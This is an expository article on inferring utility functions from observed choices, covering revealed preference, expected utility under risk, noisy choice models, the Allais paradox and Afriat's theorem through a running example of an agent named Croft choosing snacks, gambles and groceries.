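# Inferring utility functions from behaviour, and why choices fix values only near the options chosen

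## What it means to infer a utility function from choices

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest number. Economists use utility functions to predict what shoppers will buy, decision theorists use them to analyse gambles, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to work out what a person or machine is trying to achieve. An agent's utility function is rarely known in advance, so an observer has to infer it by recording what the agent did and finding numbers that would make each recorded act the best one available. Usually many functions pass that test. They tend to be similar for options close to the ones the agent chose but can differ widely for options far away, which makes it hard to predict decisions the agent has never faced.

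### Choices, menus and numbers

Dean illustrates the method with snacks in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, lecture slides for a university course in behavioural economics. An imaginary person called Croft chooses Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over Lays crisps, and Jaffa Cakes over Lays. When all three are offered, Croft chooses the Jaffa Cakes.

Each of these records includes the snack Croft took and the menu, meaning the set of options open to Croft at the time. The menu matters because if a Kit Kat had been the only option, Croft's eating it would be no evidence of how Croft ranks it against crisps. When an agent takes A while B is available, economists infer that the agent ranks A over B, and they call that ranking a revealed preference.

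We can assign Jaffa Cakes the number 3, the Kit Kat 2 and Lays 1. The rule "take the available snack with the highest number" then reproduces all four choices, so these numbers are a utility function for Croft. The numbers 100,000, −1 and −2 work equally well, and so do 1, 0.9999 and 0.998. The numbers 4, 2 and 3 fail, because under the same rule Croft would take Lays over a Kit Kat.

Dean proves that, given a finite set of options and a record of what the agent would accept from every possible menu, such a function exists if and only if two conditions hold. First, an option acceptable on a large menu must remain acceptable on any smaller menu that still contains it. Second, if two options are both acceptable on one menu, then on any larger menu that contains both, either both are acceptable or neither is. The proof builds the function one option at a time. A new option that ties with an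 old one gets the same number. One that beats all the old options gets the highest number plus one, one that loses to all of them gets the lowest number minus one, and any other gets the number halfway between its neighbours. Any other number in that gap would work too, which suggests that the sizes of the numbers mean little.

Nothing in this construction refers to pleasure, desire or deliberation. The function is a compact record of what Croft picks from which menu, and it would be the same record if Croft chose by careful reflection, by habit or by some mechanism with no inner life whatever. Whether there is also something in Croft's head that corresponds to the numbers is a further claim, and it needs further evidence. (Philosophers and economists dispute whether preferences are mental states at all.)

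Some choices fit no utility function. If Croft takes Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over Lays, and Lays over Jaffa Cakes, no assignment of numbers works, because each snack would need a higher number than the next one in the cycle. Choices can rule out utility functions only because the same numbers must apply to every menu. A commenter on the online essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* points out that without this restriction, almost any behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent actually does at each moment and 0 to everything else. Dean notes a similar problem with indifference. If an agent may pick arbitrarily among equally good options, and the observer sees only the one picked, then a function that gives every option the same number fits any record of choices. So even concluding that Croft prefers Jaffa Cakes requires assuming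 that Croft was not picking arbitrarily among equals.

### Order, and more than order

The numbers in the snack example only show the order of Croft's preferences, so economists call this utility function ordinal. If u fits Croft's choices, so does any function that ranks the snacks in the same order, whatever the gaps between its values. Some of these functions give a Kit Kat twice the value of Lays and others do not, so no experiment of this sort could establish that Croft likes a Kit Kat twice as much as Lays.

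We can learn more from choices that involve chance. A lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Croft chooses among lotteries as if seeking the highest expected utility, and is indifferent between a Kit Kat for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of Jaffa Cakes and a 30% chance of Lays. If we set the utility of Jaffa Cakes at 1 and Lays at 0, the lottery's expected utility is 0.7, so the Kit Kat's utility must also be 0.7.

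The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we replace u with u' = a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, the expected utility of every lottery changes from E to a·E + b, so the lotteries keep their order. Conversely, any function v whose expected value fits all of Croft's preferences among lotteries is just u on a different scale. Croft is indifferent between a Kit Kat and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of Jaffa Cakes and a 0.3 chance of Lays, so v(Kit Kat) must equal 0.7·v(Jaffa Cakes) + 0.3·v(Lays). If we write b for v(Lays) and a for v(Jaffa Cakes) − v(Lays), this becomes a·0.7 + b, which is a·u(Kit Kat) + b. The same argument works for any further outcome. Decision theorists therefore call the function unique up to scale and zero point, and they call this kind of utility cardinal.

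| | u | 10u + 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffa Cakes | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Kit Kat | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
| Lays | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the 70/30 lottery | 0.7 | 12 | 0.7 |

All three columns rank the snacks identically. The first two also make the Kit Kat and the lottery equal, but the squared column puts the lottery ahead, so it fits Croft's choices among snacks but not the gamble. Changing the unit or zero of the scale preserves the ratios between gaps. The step from Lays up to the Kit Kat is 70% of the step from Lays up to Jaffa Cakes in both of the first two columns (0.7/1 and 7/10). Ratios of the values themselves are not preserved, so "Jaffa Cakes are worth 1.25 times a Kit Kat" is true in the second column but not in the first. These numbers also can't show that Croft enjoys Jaffa Cakes more than somebody else does, because the other person's scale has its own arbitrary unit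 and zero.

### Where the idea came from

Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces consumer theory back to the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and others treated utility as a felt quantity of pleasure and pain rather than something inferred from choices. In the 1930s and 1940s most economists replaced this quantity with ordinal rankings, partly because nobody could observe the pleasure. They still assumed that the rankings existed in the consumer's mind.

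In a 1938 article, Paul Samuelson complained that much of the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start from purchases instead. His central requirement was that a consumer who takes A when B is available should take B only when A is not. In an addendum from the same year, quoted in Wong's *New theory*, he claimed that three postulates could support the whole theory of consumer behaviour. His aim is a little less clear than the textbooks suggest. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off, but he also wrote in 1938 that nothing in his article touched the problem of welfare economics. Hands (2014) argues in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that "revealed preference" is a broad programme containing several sharply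 different theories, and has never been a single theory.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived the idea of utility numbers whose differences are meaningful. Their example was a drinker who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is stronger, one can offer the drinker a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass with an equal chance of containing tea or milk. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they proved that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, its comparisons never run in a circle, there is always a tipping-point probability at which a gamble between a better and a worse outcome is as good as one in between, and it satisfies a condition about mixing lotteries that decision theorists now call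 the independence axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated numerical utility as practically by definition "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and didn't claim to have discovered a quantity inside the agent. They took probabilities as given, in the sense of long-run frequencies, but remarked in a footnote that one could instead derive probability and preference together.

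Outside casinos, options seldom come with stated odds, so a choice can reflect a person's beliefs as well as their values. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may think rain unlikely, or may not mind getting wet. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described an option as an act whose consequences depend on the state of the world, and laid down seven postulates about preferences among acts. From those preferences alone, he derived both a probability for each event, which he called personal probability, and a utility for each consequence. *On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts this with the approach of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who assumed objective probability to derive subjective utility, whereas Savage brought subjective probability and subjective utility into a single framework.

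### Why choices fix values nearby

*Recovering utility* (2023) proves, for a setting broad enough to cover most theories of choice under uncertainty, that whenever an experiment recovers an agent's preferences, it also recovers the utility function that goes with them. For an agent of Savage's kind, that means both the beliefs and the utilities. The step from preferences to a utility function is therefore secure, but the step from a list of past choices to preferences about everything else is not. The uniqueness results start from the agent's preferences between every pair of lotteries, while an observer has only a finite list of things the agent did. Even for ordinary snacks, a complete record of choices would take more than a thousand menus for ten options and more than a million for twenty.

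In economics and statistics, data and assumptions identify a utility function when they determine it up to differences that no choice could reveal, such as its scale. Short of that, the observer is left with a feasible set, which contains every utility function that fits the observed choices under the stated assumptions. The central claim about such sets is that their members agree closely about options near those the agent was observed to take or nearly take, but may disagree widely about distant choices, which are choices between options unlike any of those. This is right as a rule of thumb, but "near" can mean at least three things, and the claim holds for a different reason in each case.

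Options can be near each other in the sense of being similar. A 45-gram Kit Kat is much like a 40-gram one, so Croft probably values them similarly. If the 40-gram bar has a utility of 0.7, on the scale where Lays are 0 and Jaffa Cakes 1, and each extra gram changes its utility by at most 0.01, then the 45-gram bar lies between 0.65 and 0.75. A 400-gram bar lies between −2.9 and 4.3, a range several times wider than the distance from Lays to Jaffa Cakes. These ranges depend on the limit of 0.01 per gram, which the observer assumed and Croft's choices did not establish. Such an assumption can fail even for bars that are almost identical, because a trace of peanut makes a bar very different to someone with a peanut allergy. A stronger assumption can extend the inference to options that are much less similar. If utility is exactly proportional to weight, the utility of one bar determines that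 of a ten-kilogram bar, but the observer needs a reason to believe in the proportionality.

Two options can also be near each other in the sense that the agent finds them almost equally attractive. Suppose Croft takes the Kit Kat over a lottery with a 65% chance of Jaffa Cakes (and Lays otherwise), but gives it up when the chance rises to 75%. If Lays has utility 0 and Jaffa Cakes have utility 1, the utility of the Kit Kat must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. If Croft had only turned down a 5% chance of Jaffa Cakes, the observer would know only that the Kit Kat's utility is at least 0.05. A choice between very different options, such as a job abroad and a job at home, can still allow a tight comparison if the person agonises over it. But an observer who sees Croft take Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat once can't tell whether the preference was slight or overwhelming without a change in the menu or some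 record of how often Croft wavers. The observer also learns nothing from an option that would have been a close call but never appeared on a menu.

The remaining sense concerns probabilities. If option A gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and option B gives it qᵢ, the difference in their expected utilities is the sum, over all outcomes, of (pᵢ − qᵢ)·uᵢ. Any outcome that is equally likely under both options drops out. Croft's house has the same small chance of burning down this afternoon whichever snack Croft eats, so the choice of snack is compatible with any utility for the fire. Now suppose that fetching the Jaffa Cakes means switching on a faulty lamp, which adds a one-in-a-million risk of fire, and that Croft knows this and fetches them anyway. Since Croft values the Jaffa Cakes 0.3 more than the Kit Kat, this choice puts a lower bound of about −300,000 on the fire's utility but doesn't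 determine its value.

The relevant change in probability is the one the agent believes the choice makes. If Croft doesn't know that the lamp is faulty, the observer learns nothing from the choice about how Croft values a fire. The outcome itself can be as remote from ordinary experience as one likes. A heart patient who chooses between tablets and an operation that kills one patient in twenty changes their probability of death by several percentage points, so an observer can learn a good deal from that choice about how the patient values death, which no living person has experienced.

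## Inferring utilities from choices between gambles

The heart patient who takes tablets instead of having the operation is choosing between two lotteries, and an observer can write that choice as an inequality. Suppose an agent who maximises expected utility takes lottery A when lottery B is available. Write p_A(o) and p_B(o) for the probabilities of outcome o under the two lotteries. Since A's expected utility must be at least as high as B's,

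Σ (p_A(o) − p_B(o))·u(o) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers every possible outcome. The observer knows the probabilities and wants to find the utilities. The inequality is linear, because each unknown utility only has a known number in front of it.

As with the fire in Croft's house, an outcome that is equally likely under both options cancels out of the comparison, even if it is likely and very valuable. Suppose Croft has to choose between two lotteries that each give a 10% chance of a million dollars. If Croft doesn't win the million, one lottery pays $50 and the other gives a 60% chance of $100 and otherwise pays nothing. Croft may be thinking only of the million, but it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both lotteries, so the choice depends only on the utilities of $50, $100 and nothing.

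### What a few choices leave open

Let's set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and assume that Croft prefers more money to less. Croft makes three choices involving gambles, and gets $0 from any gamble that doesn't pay out.

| Croft takes | Croft turns down | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for sure | a 60% chance of $100 | u($50) ≥ 0.6 |
| a 70% chance of $100 | $50 for sure | u($50) ≤ 0.7 |
| $50 for sure | a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 million | u($1 million) ≤ 1,000·u($50) |

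The utility of $50 therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The utility of a million is at least 1, because a million is better than $100, and at most 1,000 × 0.7 = 700. So Croft's choices leave a range of 0.1 for the $50 and 699 for the million.

The feasible set contains the pairs of values that satisfy all three inequalities, so it is a little more informative than the two separate ranges. If u($50) is 0.6, for example, the utility of the million can be at most 600. With more outcomes the set has more dimensions, but it always has flat sides, one for each choice that rules out values the other choices allow. A routine calculation, a linear programme, can therefore find the lowest and highest utility that an outcome could have.

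We can predict a new choice when every utility function in the feasible set implies the same decision. Croft will take a 75% chance of $100 over $50, because 0.75 is more than 0.7. Croft will also refuse a 1-in-2,000 chance of a million, having refused better odds. But we can't predict whether Croft would give up $50 for a 1% chance of a million, because the utility of that gamble could be anything from 0.01 to 7. Chen and Liu (2026) describe two uses of such sets in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*. Some researchers design each new question to shrink the set as much as possible. Others take the set as given and recommend the option that does best under the least favourable utility function in it.

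The million's utility looks like the uncertain one partly because we fixed the scale at $0 and $100. If we had instead set u($0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, the million would have an exact utility, and the utility of $100 could be anything from 1/700 to 1. On either scale, Croft's choices don't determine exactly how the million's utility compares with those of the smaller sums.

Assumptions about the shape of the function can shrink the set, though they help more for some amounts than for others. Economists often assume that utility is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more than the one before. For Croft, this raises the minimum utility of $75 from 0.6 to 0.8, since a concave function can't fall below the straight line between its values at $50 and $100. But it doesn't tighten the upper limit on the utility of $1 million. Utility could be rising by as much as 0.008 per dollar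 between $50 and $100, and a concave function could keep rising at that rate, reaching about 8,000 at $1 million. The single refusal of a 1-in-1,000 gamble already sets a much lower limit.

### Searching for the point of indifference

An experimenter who can choose the questions doesn't have to wait for informative choices. To measure u($50), the experimenter offers Croft either $50 for sure or a chance p of $100, and adjusts p until Croft has no preference, at which point u($50) = p. The quickest simple method is to start at p = 0.5 and halve the remaining interval after each answer. If Croft prefers the $50, the next question uses p = 0.75. If Croft then prefers the gamble, the next uses p = 0.625. Ten answers narrow the utility to an interval about 0.001 wide.

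Once the experimenter has an indifference probability for every outcome, they can predict choices between complicated lotteries by substitution. Suppose Croft's indifference probabilities are 0.65 for $50 and 0.3 for $20. In a coin flip between $50 and $20, we can replace the $50 with a 65% chance of $100 and the $20 with a 30% chance of $100. The coin flip is then as good as a 47.5% chance of $100, so Croft should prefer it to a 45% chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies this substitution, which depends on the independence axiom.

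To measure the utility of an outcome better than $100, such as $1 million, the experimenter offers a choice between $100 for sure and a chance q of $1 million. When the subject is indifferent, u($1 million) = 1/q. If we know only that q lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, the utility lies between 500 and 1,000, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in q can change the utility by a factor of two. The experimenter could avoid tiny probabilities by measuring in stages, from $100 to $1,000, then to $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, but the errors would multiply. If each of the four ratios may be 10% too high or too low, the final figure may be 46% too high or 34% too low.

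### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

Croft has made no mistakes so far, but Chen and Liu cite evidence that real people's risky choices are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. One careless answer can leave the feasible set empty. If Croft once takes a 55% chance of $100 over the $50, Croft's choices together imply that u($50) is at most 0.55 and at least 0.6. A mistake can also throw off the halving method, because it never returns to a range of probabilities that it has discarded. If Croft's true indifference point is 0.65 and Croft mistakenly takes the gamble at p = 0.5, the probabilities in later questions can only rise back towards 0.5.

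A noisy choice model allows for such slips by making better options more likely to be chosen without making them certain. Let d be the expected utility of A minus that of B. In the commonest version, the agent chooses A with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)),

where β measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in utility. Chen and Liu derive this formula by adding a random error to the expected utility of each lottery and letting the agent take whichever total is higher. (The errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.) Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't separate the size of the utilities from the amount of noise. Fixing the scale, as we did with $0 and $100, removes the ambiguity.

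Noise in an agent's choices can help the observer, because how often the agent picks one option over another is evidence of how much better that option is. If β = 10, the agent picks an option whose utility is higher by 0.14 about 80% of the time.

How much we can learn this way depends on how close the choice is. Statisticians measure the evidence in an observation by its Fisher information. For a yes-or-no observation, this is the square of the rate at which P changes with the unknown quantity, divided by the variance of the observation. Here P changes with d at the rate βP(1−P), and the variance is P(1−P), so one choice carries the following information about d:

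[βP(1−P)]² / [P(1−P)] = β²P(1−P).

This is 0.25β² when P = 0.5 and 0.0099β² when P = 0.99, about 25 times less. If β is 10 and the options start out level, raising the advantage of option A by 0.14 raises the agent's rate of choosing A from 50% to 80%, which a hundred choices would make obvious. If A is already ahead by 0.46, the same increase raises the rate from 99.0% to 99.8%, and a hundred choices would probably include at most one choice of B in either case. With n independent choices, the standard error of a good estimate of d is roughly 1/(β√(nP(1−P))). For β = 10, a hundred choices give a standard error of 0.02 at P = 0.5 and 0.1 at P = 0.99.

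Suppose we know that u($50) = 0.65 and β = 10, and we watch Croft choose a hundred times between $50 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million. If the million's true utility is 650, the two options are equally good, and the formula gives a standard error of about 20 for the million's utility, or 3%. The size of the prize makes up for the tiny probability. But if the true utility is 3, Croft will most likely take the $50 all hundred times, and the standard error is about 250. To measure a utility of 3, we would have to offer odds that make the two options about equally good, here a chance of about 22%. An experimenter can search for those odds, but someone who only observes Croft's life must rely on them coming up by chance.

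Estimates from lopsided choices also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose Croft takes one option 75% of the time in one pair and 99.99% of the time in another. Under the formula above, the utility difference in the second pair is about 8.4 times as large as in the first. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as some economists assume, it is only 5.5 times as large. The two models give very similar results for close choices. If Croft also sometimes presses the wrong button regardless of what is at stake, the frequency of rare choices may depend more on these slips than on utility.

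Chen and Liu's method estimates β and the utility of every sum of money in the lotteries. The estimates are unique if the choices are not completely random and the questions vary the probabilities of those sums in enough independent ways. The method joins the estimated utilities with straight lines, but other curves through the same points fit the choices equally well. The error bound they prove for the whole function depends on the widest gap between neighbouring sums. If Croft's lotteries involve only $0, $50, $100 and $1 million, that gap is $999,900.

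### How local choices could fix everything

There is a good argument from the independence axiom that this pessimism about distant choices is misplaced, at least for agents who maximise expected utility. For any lotteries A, B and C, and any proportion λ between 0 and 1, the axiom requires an agent to prefer A to B exactly when it prefers the mixture λA + (1−λ)C to the mixture λB + (1−λ)C. The share of C is the same in both mixtures, so it should make no difference to the choice.

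If an agent obeys the axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, the lotteries it ranks as equally good form flat, parallel surfaces, because all the lotteries on a surface have the same value of Σp(o)·u(o). With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle, and the surfaces become parallel straight lines. We can therefore find the slope of every line from a tiny piece of one.

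Suppose that Croft holds a ticket with a one-third chance each of nothing, $100 and $1 million. We offer to take a small probability ε away from the $100 and divide it, giving a share t to the million and the rest to nothing. The change in Croft's expected utility is

ε·(t·u($1 million) − 1).

If Croft is indifferent when t is 1/500, then u($1 million) = 500, however small ε is. Comparing almost identical tickets thus lets us predict whether Croft would give up a sure $100 for a 1% chance of $1 million, even though neither option resembles those tickets. The same procedure works for any number of outcomes, so exact preferences among lotteries very close to one that contains every outcome fix all the utilities.

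Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, show that an experimenter can estimate an agent's preferences over all lotteries with a fixed list of prizes by asking only about lotteries from one small region. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that the region is solid, so that the questions vary the probability of every prize. As the number of questions grows, the estimates converge on the agent's preferences.

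I think the argument is valid, and it refutes any claim that choices among similar lotteries can never settle choices among very different ones. The first difficulty in applying it to data is noise. Shrinking every difference in probability to a hundredth also shrinks d to a hundredth, so the agent's choices become close to coin flips. d also depends on the utilities only a hundredth as strongly. The information about the utilities therefore falls by a factor of 100², and we need 10,000 times as many choices for the same precision, even though the information formula seems to favour choices that are close to coin flips. The loss would be smaller if people made finer distinctions when comparing similar lotteries, and some models do let the noise vary from one decision to another.

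The agent must also treat the stated probabilities as true and respond to differences of perhaps one in 100,000. Outside an experiment, the observer would have to know what probabilities the agent believed. The gambles must include every outcome being valued, since an observer can't learn how much the agent values a million from choices between tickets with no chance of winning it. Few people would agree to an experiment in which one possible outcome was their own death.

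### When the axiom fails

Even perfect measurements near one lottery would be enough only if the agent obeyed the independence axiom everywhere, and people often break it. Ke and Zhao (2023), in *From Local Utility to Neural Networks*, give a version of the best-known example, the Allais paradox. A person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $1.5 million, an 87% chance of $1 million and a 3% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between a 13% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $1.5 million, with nothing otherwise. Ke and Zhao say that most people take the certain million in the first decision and the chance of $1.5 million in the second.

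No utility function fits both choices unless the person is exactly indifferent in both decisions. If we set u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($1.5 million) = v, taking the certain million requires 1 ≥ 0.87 + 0.10v, so v is at most 1.3. Taking the 10% chance of $1.5 million requires 0.10v ≥ 0.13, so v is at least 1.3. The two decisions differ only in an 87% chance of the same outcome under either option, which is $1 million in the first decision and nothing in the second. By the independence axiom, that shared outcome shouldn't affect the choice.

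Anyone who commits the Allais violation must also violate the axiom when comparing some lotteries that are nearly the same. Ke and Zhao think it plausible that certainty loses its special appeal when the alternative is almost certain too, but they point out that if every lottery had a neighbourhood in which the full axiom held, it would hold for all lotteries. The indifference surfaces would have the same slope in any two neighbourhoods that overlap, and a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods connects any two lotteries, so the slope would be the same everywhere.

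The economist Mark Machina proposed a way to analyse such people in 1982. As Ke and Zhao describe it, he assumed that a person's overall evaluation of lotteries, V, changes smoothly with the probabilities, without assuming that it is an average of fixed utilities. Near any lottery p, a smooth function is approximately linear, so for a nearby lottery q,

V(q) − V(p) ≈ Σ (q(o) − p(o))·u_p(o).

The function u_p is a local utility function. It works like an ordinary utility function for small changes to the lottery p, but another lottery may have a different local utility function.

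In an invented example, let a be the probability of $0 and c the probability of $1.5 million, with $1 million as the only other outcome. A person who prefers gambles with higher V = 0.5c − 2a + 0.5a² makes both of the Allais choices. Moving probability from $1 million to $1.5 million raises V at a rate of 0.5, while moving it from $0 to $1 million raises V at a rate of 2 − a. If we set the local utilities of $0 and $1 million at 0 and 1, the local utility of $1.5 million is 1 + 0.5/(2 − a). It rises from about 1.25 when $1 million is almost certain, so that a is close to 0, to about 1.5 when $0 is almost certain and a is close to 1.

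Suppose an observer measures this person's preferences around the certain million with perfect accuracy. The observer finds a utility of 1.25 for $1.5 million and predicts that the person will prefer a 13% chance of $1 million to a 10% chance of $1.5 million, since 0.13 is more than 0.125. This prediction is wrong, and more measurements near the certain million won't improve it, because the observer has already measured everything there correctly. Only choices involving a substantial risk of getting nothing would reveal that the local utility changes.

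Ke and Zhao prefer a model in which the change is abrupt. They weaken the axiom so that the space of lotteries divides into finitely many regions, with V exactly linear inside each one. (A common kind of neural network computes the same functions, hence their title.) Measurements made near one point in a region hold exactly up to the region's edge, but an observer whose data all come from that region cannot tell where the edge is.

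Even without the axiom, an estimate made near one lottery remains a good guide to lotteries a little further away if local utilities vary slowly. But the observer needs some limit on how fast they vary, and choices near the first lottery don't provide one. Even within expected utility theory, a utility function fitted to small gambles may be a poor guide to large ones. Matthew Rabin proved that, under this theory, mild but persistent caution about small bets would imply absurd caution about large ones.

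### What experiments can recover

If we give up the independence axiom, we have to ask questions across the whole range of options we care about. Chambers and colleagues prove that such questions can reveal an agent's preferences even if we don't assume expected utility. The options used in the questions must come arbitrarily close to every option in the range, and the experimenter must eventually compare every pair of the options used. The experimenter must also restrict the kinds of preference under consideration, ruling out, for example, broad regions of indifference. Under these conditions, if we keep fitting preferences to all the answers so far, they converge on the agent's own. A similar result holds when the agent makes mistakes, provided that the agent chooses the better option more than half the time and the experimenter picks questions at random from the full range.

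The restrictions are needed because a utility function can fit the data perfectly and still have a large error. In one of their examples, Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experiment never offers him 0. Consider a utility function that is 1 at the number 0, drops to 0 at a tiny number such as 0.001, and then rises steadily back to 1. This function fits every choice if all the numbers offered so far are larger than 0.001. As the experiment offers smaller numbers, we can move the drop closer to 0, so some function of this kind always fits. But every such function gives 0, Bob's least favourite number, the same utility as 1, his favourite.

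Estimating utilities from choices between gambles can take a very large number of questions. For expected utility over d prizes, with errors that become rarer as the difference in utility grows, Chambers and colleagues can guarantee that a sample size proportional to (1/η)^(8(d−1)+4) is enough, where η is the permitted error in the utilities. With three prizes, halving the permitted error multiplies this sample size by 2²⁰, or about a million. This is an upper limit for questions picked at random, and an experimenter who concentrates on close choices should need far fewer.

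*Recovering utility*, by the same three economists, shows that recovering preferences also recovers the utility function, but cautions that this step can fail even when the utility function is unique apart from its scale. Suppose we know an agent's preferences exactly and represent them by v/k plus a constant, where v is a correct utility function. This representation is correct for every value of k, but as k grows, the differences between outcomes shrink towards zero, and in the limit the function makes the agent indifferent to everything. To prevent this, the paper considers lotteries over sums of money between a lowest amount a and a highest amount b, assumes that more is better, and fixes u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1. The result then holds, but only for sums between a and b. If b is $100, no number of questions about these lotteries will reveal the utility of $1 million.

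## Inferring preferences from purchases

An observer who watches Croft choose between two gambles learns how Croft ranks those two. A purchase is more informative, because the buyer has turned down everything else the same money could have bought. Suppose rice and beans each cost $1 a kilo, and Croft spends $10 on five kilos of each, written (5, 5). Croft could have had (10, 0), (2, 8) or many other mixtures for the same price. If Croft bought the best bundle available, (5, 5) is at least as good as all of them.

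If more of both foods is always better, any bundle that costs less than $10 must be strictly worse than the one Croft chose. For example, Croft could have bought (4, 5) for $9 and spent the last dollar on a little more of both foods. Croft also turned down that larger bundle, which is better than (4, 5).

In general, let xᵢ be the bundle someone buys on occasion i and pᵢ the prices at the time. At those prices, bundle xⱼ costs pᵢ·xⱼ, the sum of each price times the matching quantity. The purchase reveals xᵢ to be at least as good as xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, and strictly better if pᵢ·xⱼ < pᵢ·xᵢ. The observer has to know the prices, the budget and what was in stock. If the shop had only five kilos of beans left, Croft could not have bought (2, 8) and so did not reject it. The observer also has to assume that Croft's tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next.

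### Cycles and Afriat's theorem

Suppose the price of beans rises to $2, and Croft spends $16 on (2, 7). Croft could have bought (5, 5) for $15, so (2, 7) must be strictly better than (5, 5). But at the old prices Croft chose (5, 5) when (2, 7) would have cost only $9, so (5, 5) must be strictly better than (2, 7). No utility function that rises with the quantities can fit both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles. It requires that if a chain of purchases reveals xᵢ to be at least as good as xⱼ, then xᵢ did not cost less than xⱼ when the buyer bought xⱼ. With three or more goods, comparing purchases only in pairs can miss a cycle, because the cycle can run through several bundles even though no two purchases contradict each other.

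Real buyers often violate the axiom slightly, and economists measure the violation by how much money the buyer seems to have wasted. Croft could have saved $1 out of $10 on one occasion or $1 out of $16 on the other. Treating either missed saving as a mistake breaks the cycle, so we need to allow for only the smaller waste, 6.25%. The test requires only prices and purchases, and researchers have also applied it to language models.

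In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a buyer passes this test, some utility function fits their purchases. His theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function could have made a given set of purchases if and only if the purchases contain no revealed preference cycle that includes a strict preference.

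Afriat also showed how to build the function. For each purchase i, we look for a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here λᵢ is the extra utility that one more dollar would have brought the buyer on occasion i. The right-hand side estimates the utility of bundle xⱼ by adding the difference in cost, converted into utility at the rate λᵢ, to the utility of xᵢ. If extra goods add less and less utility, the true utility of xⱼ cannot exceed this straight-line estimate. When xⱼ was affordable on occasion i, the cost difference is zero or negative, so Uⱼ is no larger than Uᵢ. A cycle with a strict preference would therefore require some bundle's utility to be less than itself.

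Once we have numbers that satisfy the inequalities, we can give any bundle x the lowest of its straight-line estimates:

u(x) = minᵢ {Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ)}.

This function fits every purchase, but many values of Uᵢ and λᵢ usually satisfy the inequalities, and functions of other shapes fit too. Any rescaling that keeps the order of the bundles also fits, because purchases only show an ordering. The uncertainty that matters is about which bundles the buyer values equally, so we can measure it in kilos of a good.

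### What one purchase leaves open

Let's go back to the $10 purchase of (5, 5). If Croft had d extra kilos of rice, how many kilos of beans, y, would make (5 + d, y) exactly as good as (5, 5)?

If y were less than 5 − d, the new bundle would cost less than $10 at the original prices, so it would be strictly worse than (5, 5). If y were more than 5, the new bundle would contain more of both foods, so it would be strictly better. So y must lie between 5 − d and 5, or between 0 and 5 if d is more than 5. (If Croft would be better off even with no beans, we can count y as 0.) For d = 0.1 the range is 4.9 to 5, and for d = 4 it is 1 to 5. Up to d = 5, the width of the range equals the distance from the bundle Croft bought.

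Ordinary buyers lie at both ends of the range. Someone who treats a kilo of rice and a kilo of beans as interchangeable would be indifferent between all the $10 bundles and might pick (5, 5). For this buyer, y is 5 − d. Someone who wants the two foods in equal amounts and has almost no use for extra rice would also buy (5, 5), but for this buyer y is close to 5. A buyer whose utility is the product of the two quantities would buy (5, 5) as well, and for this buyer y is 25/(5 + d), or about 2.8 kilos when d = 4.

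If Croft's preferences are smooth, the purchase also tells us the rate at which Croft would trade beans for rice at (5, 5). The shop was in effect exchanging them one for one. If Croft would have given up more than a kilo of beans for another kilo of rice, Croft could have gained by buying slightly more rice and slightly fewer beans. If Croft would have given up less than a kilo, Croft could have gained by buying slightly less rice and slightly more beans. The rate must therefore be exactly one for one, so y is very close to 5 − d when d is small.

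The purchase doesn't show how fast this rate falls as Croft gets more rice. If we assume that it falls by at most 0.4 for each extra kilo, y can be at most 5 − d + 0.2d² until d reaches 2.5. The rate could have fallen to zero by then, so the maximum y stays at 3.75 for any larger d. The range for y is only 4.9 to 4.902 at d = 0.1, but it is still 1 to 3.75 at d = 4. Smoothness therefore makes the estimate much more precise near the purchase, while the estimate further away depends on the limit we assumed for how fast the rate falls. We know the exact rate at the purchase only because Croft bought some of each food. If Croft had bought (10, 0), we would know only that Croft wouldn't give up more than a kilo of rice for the first kilo of beans.

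### Adding a second purchase

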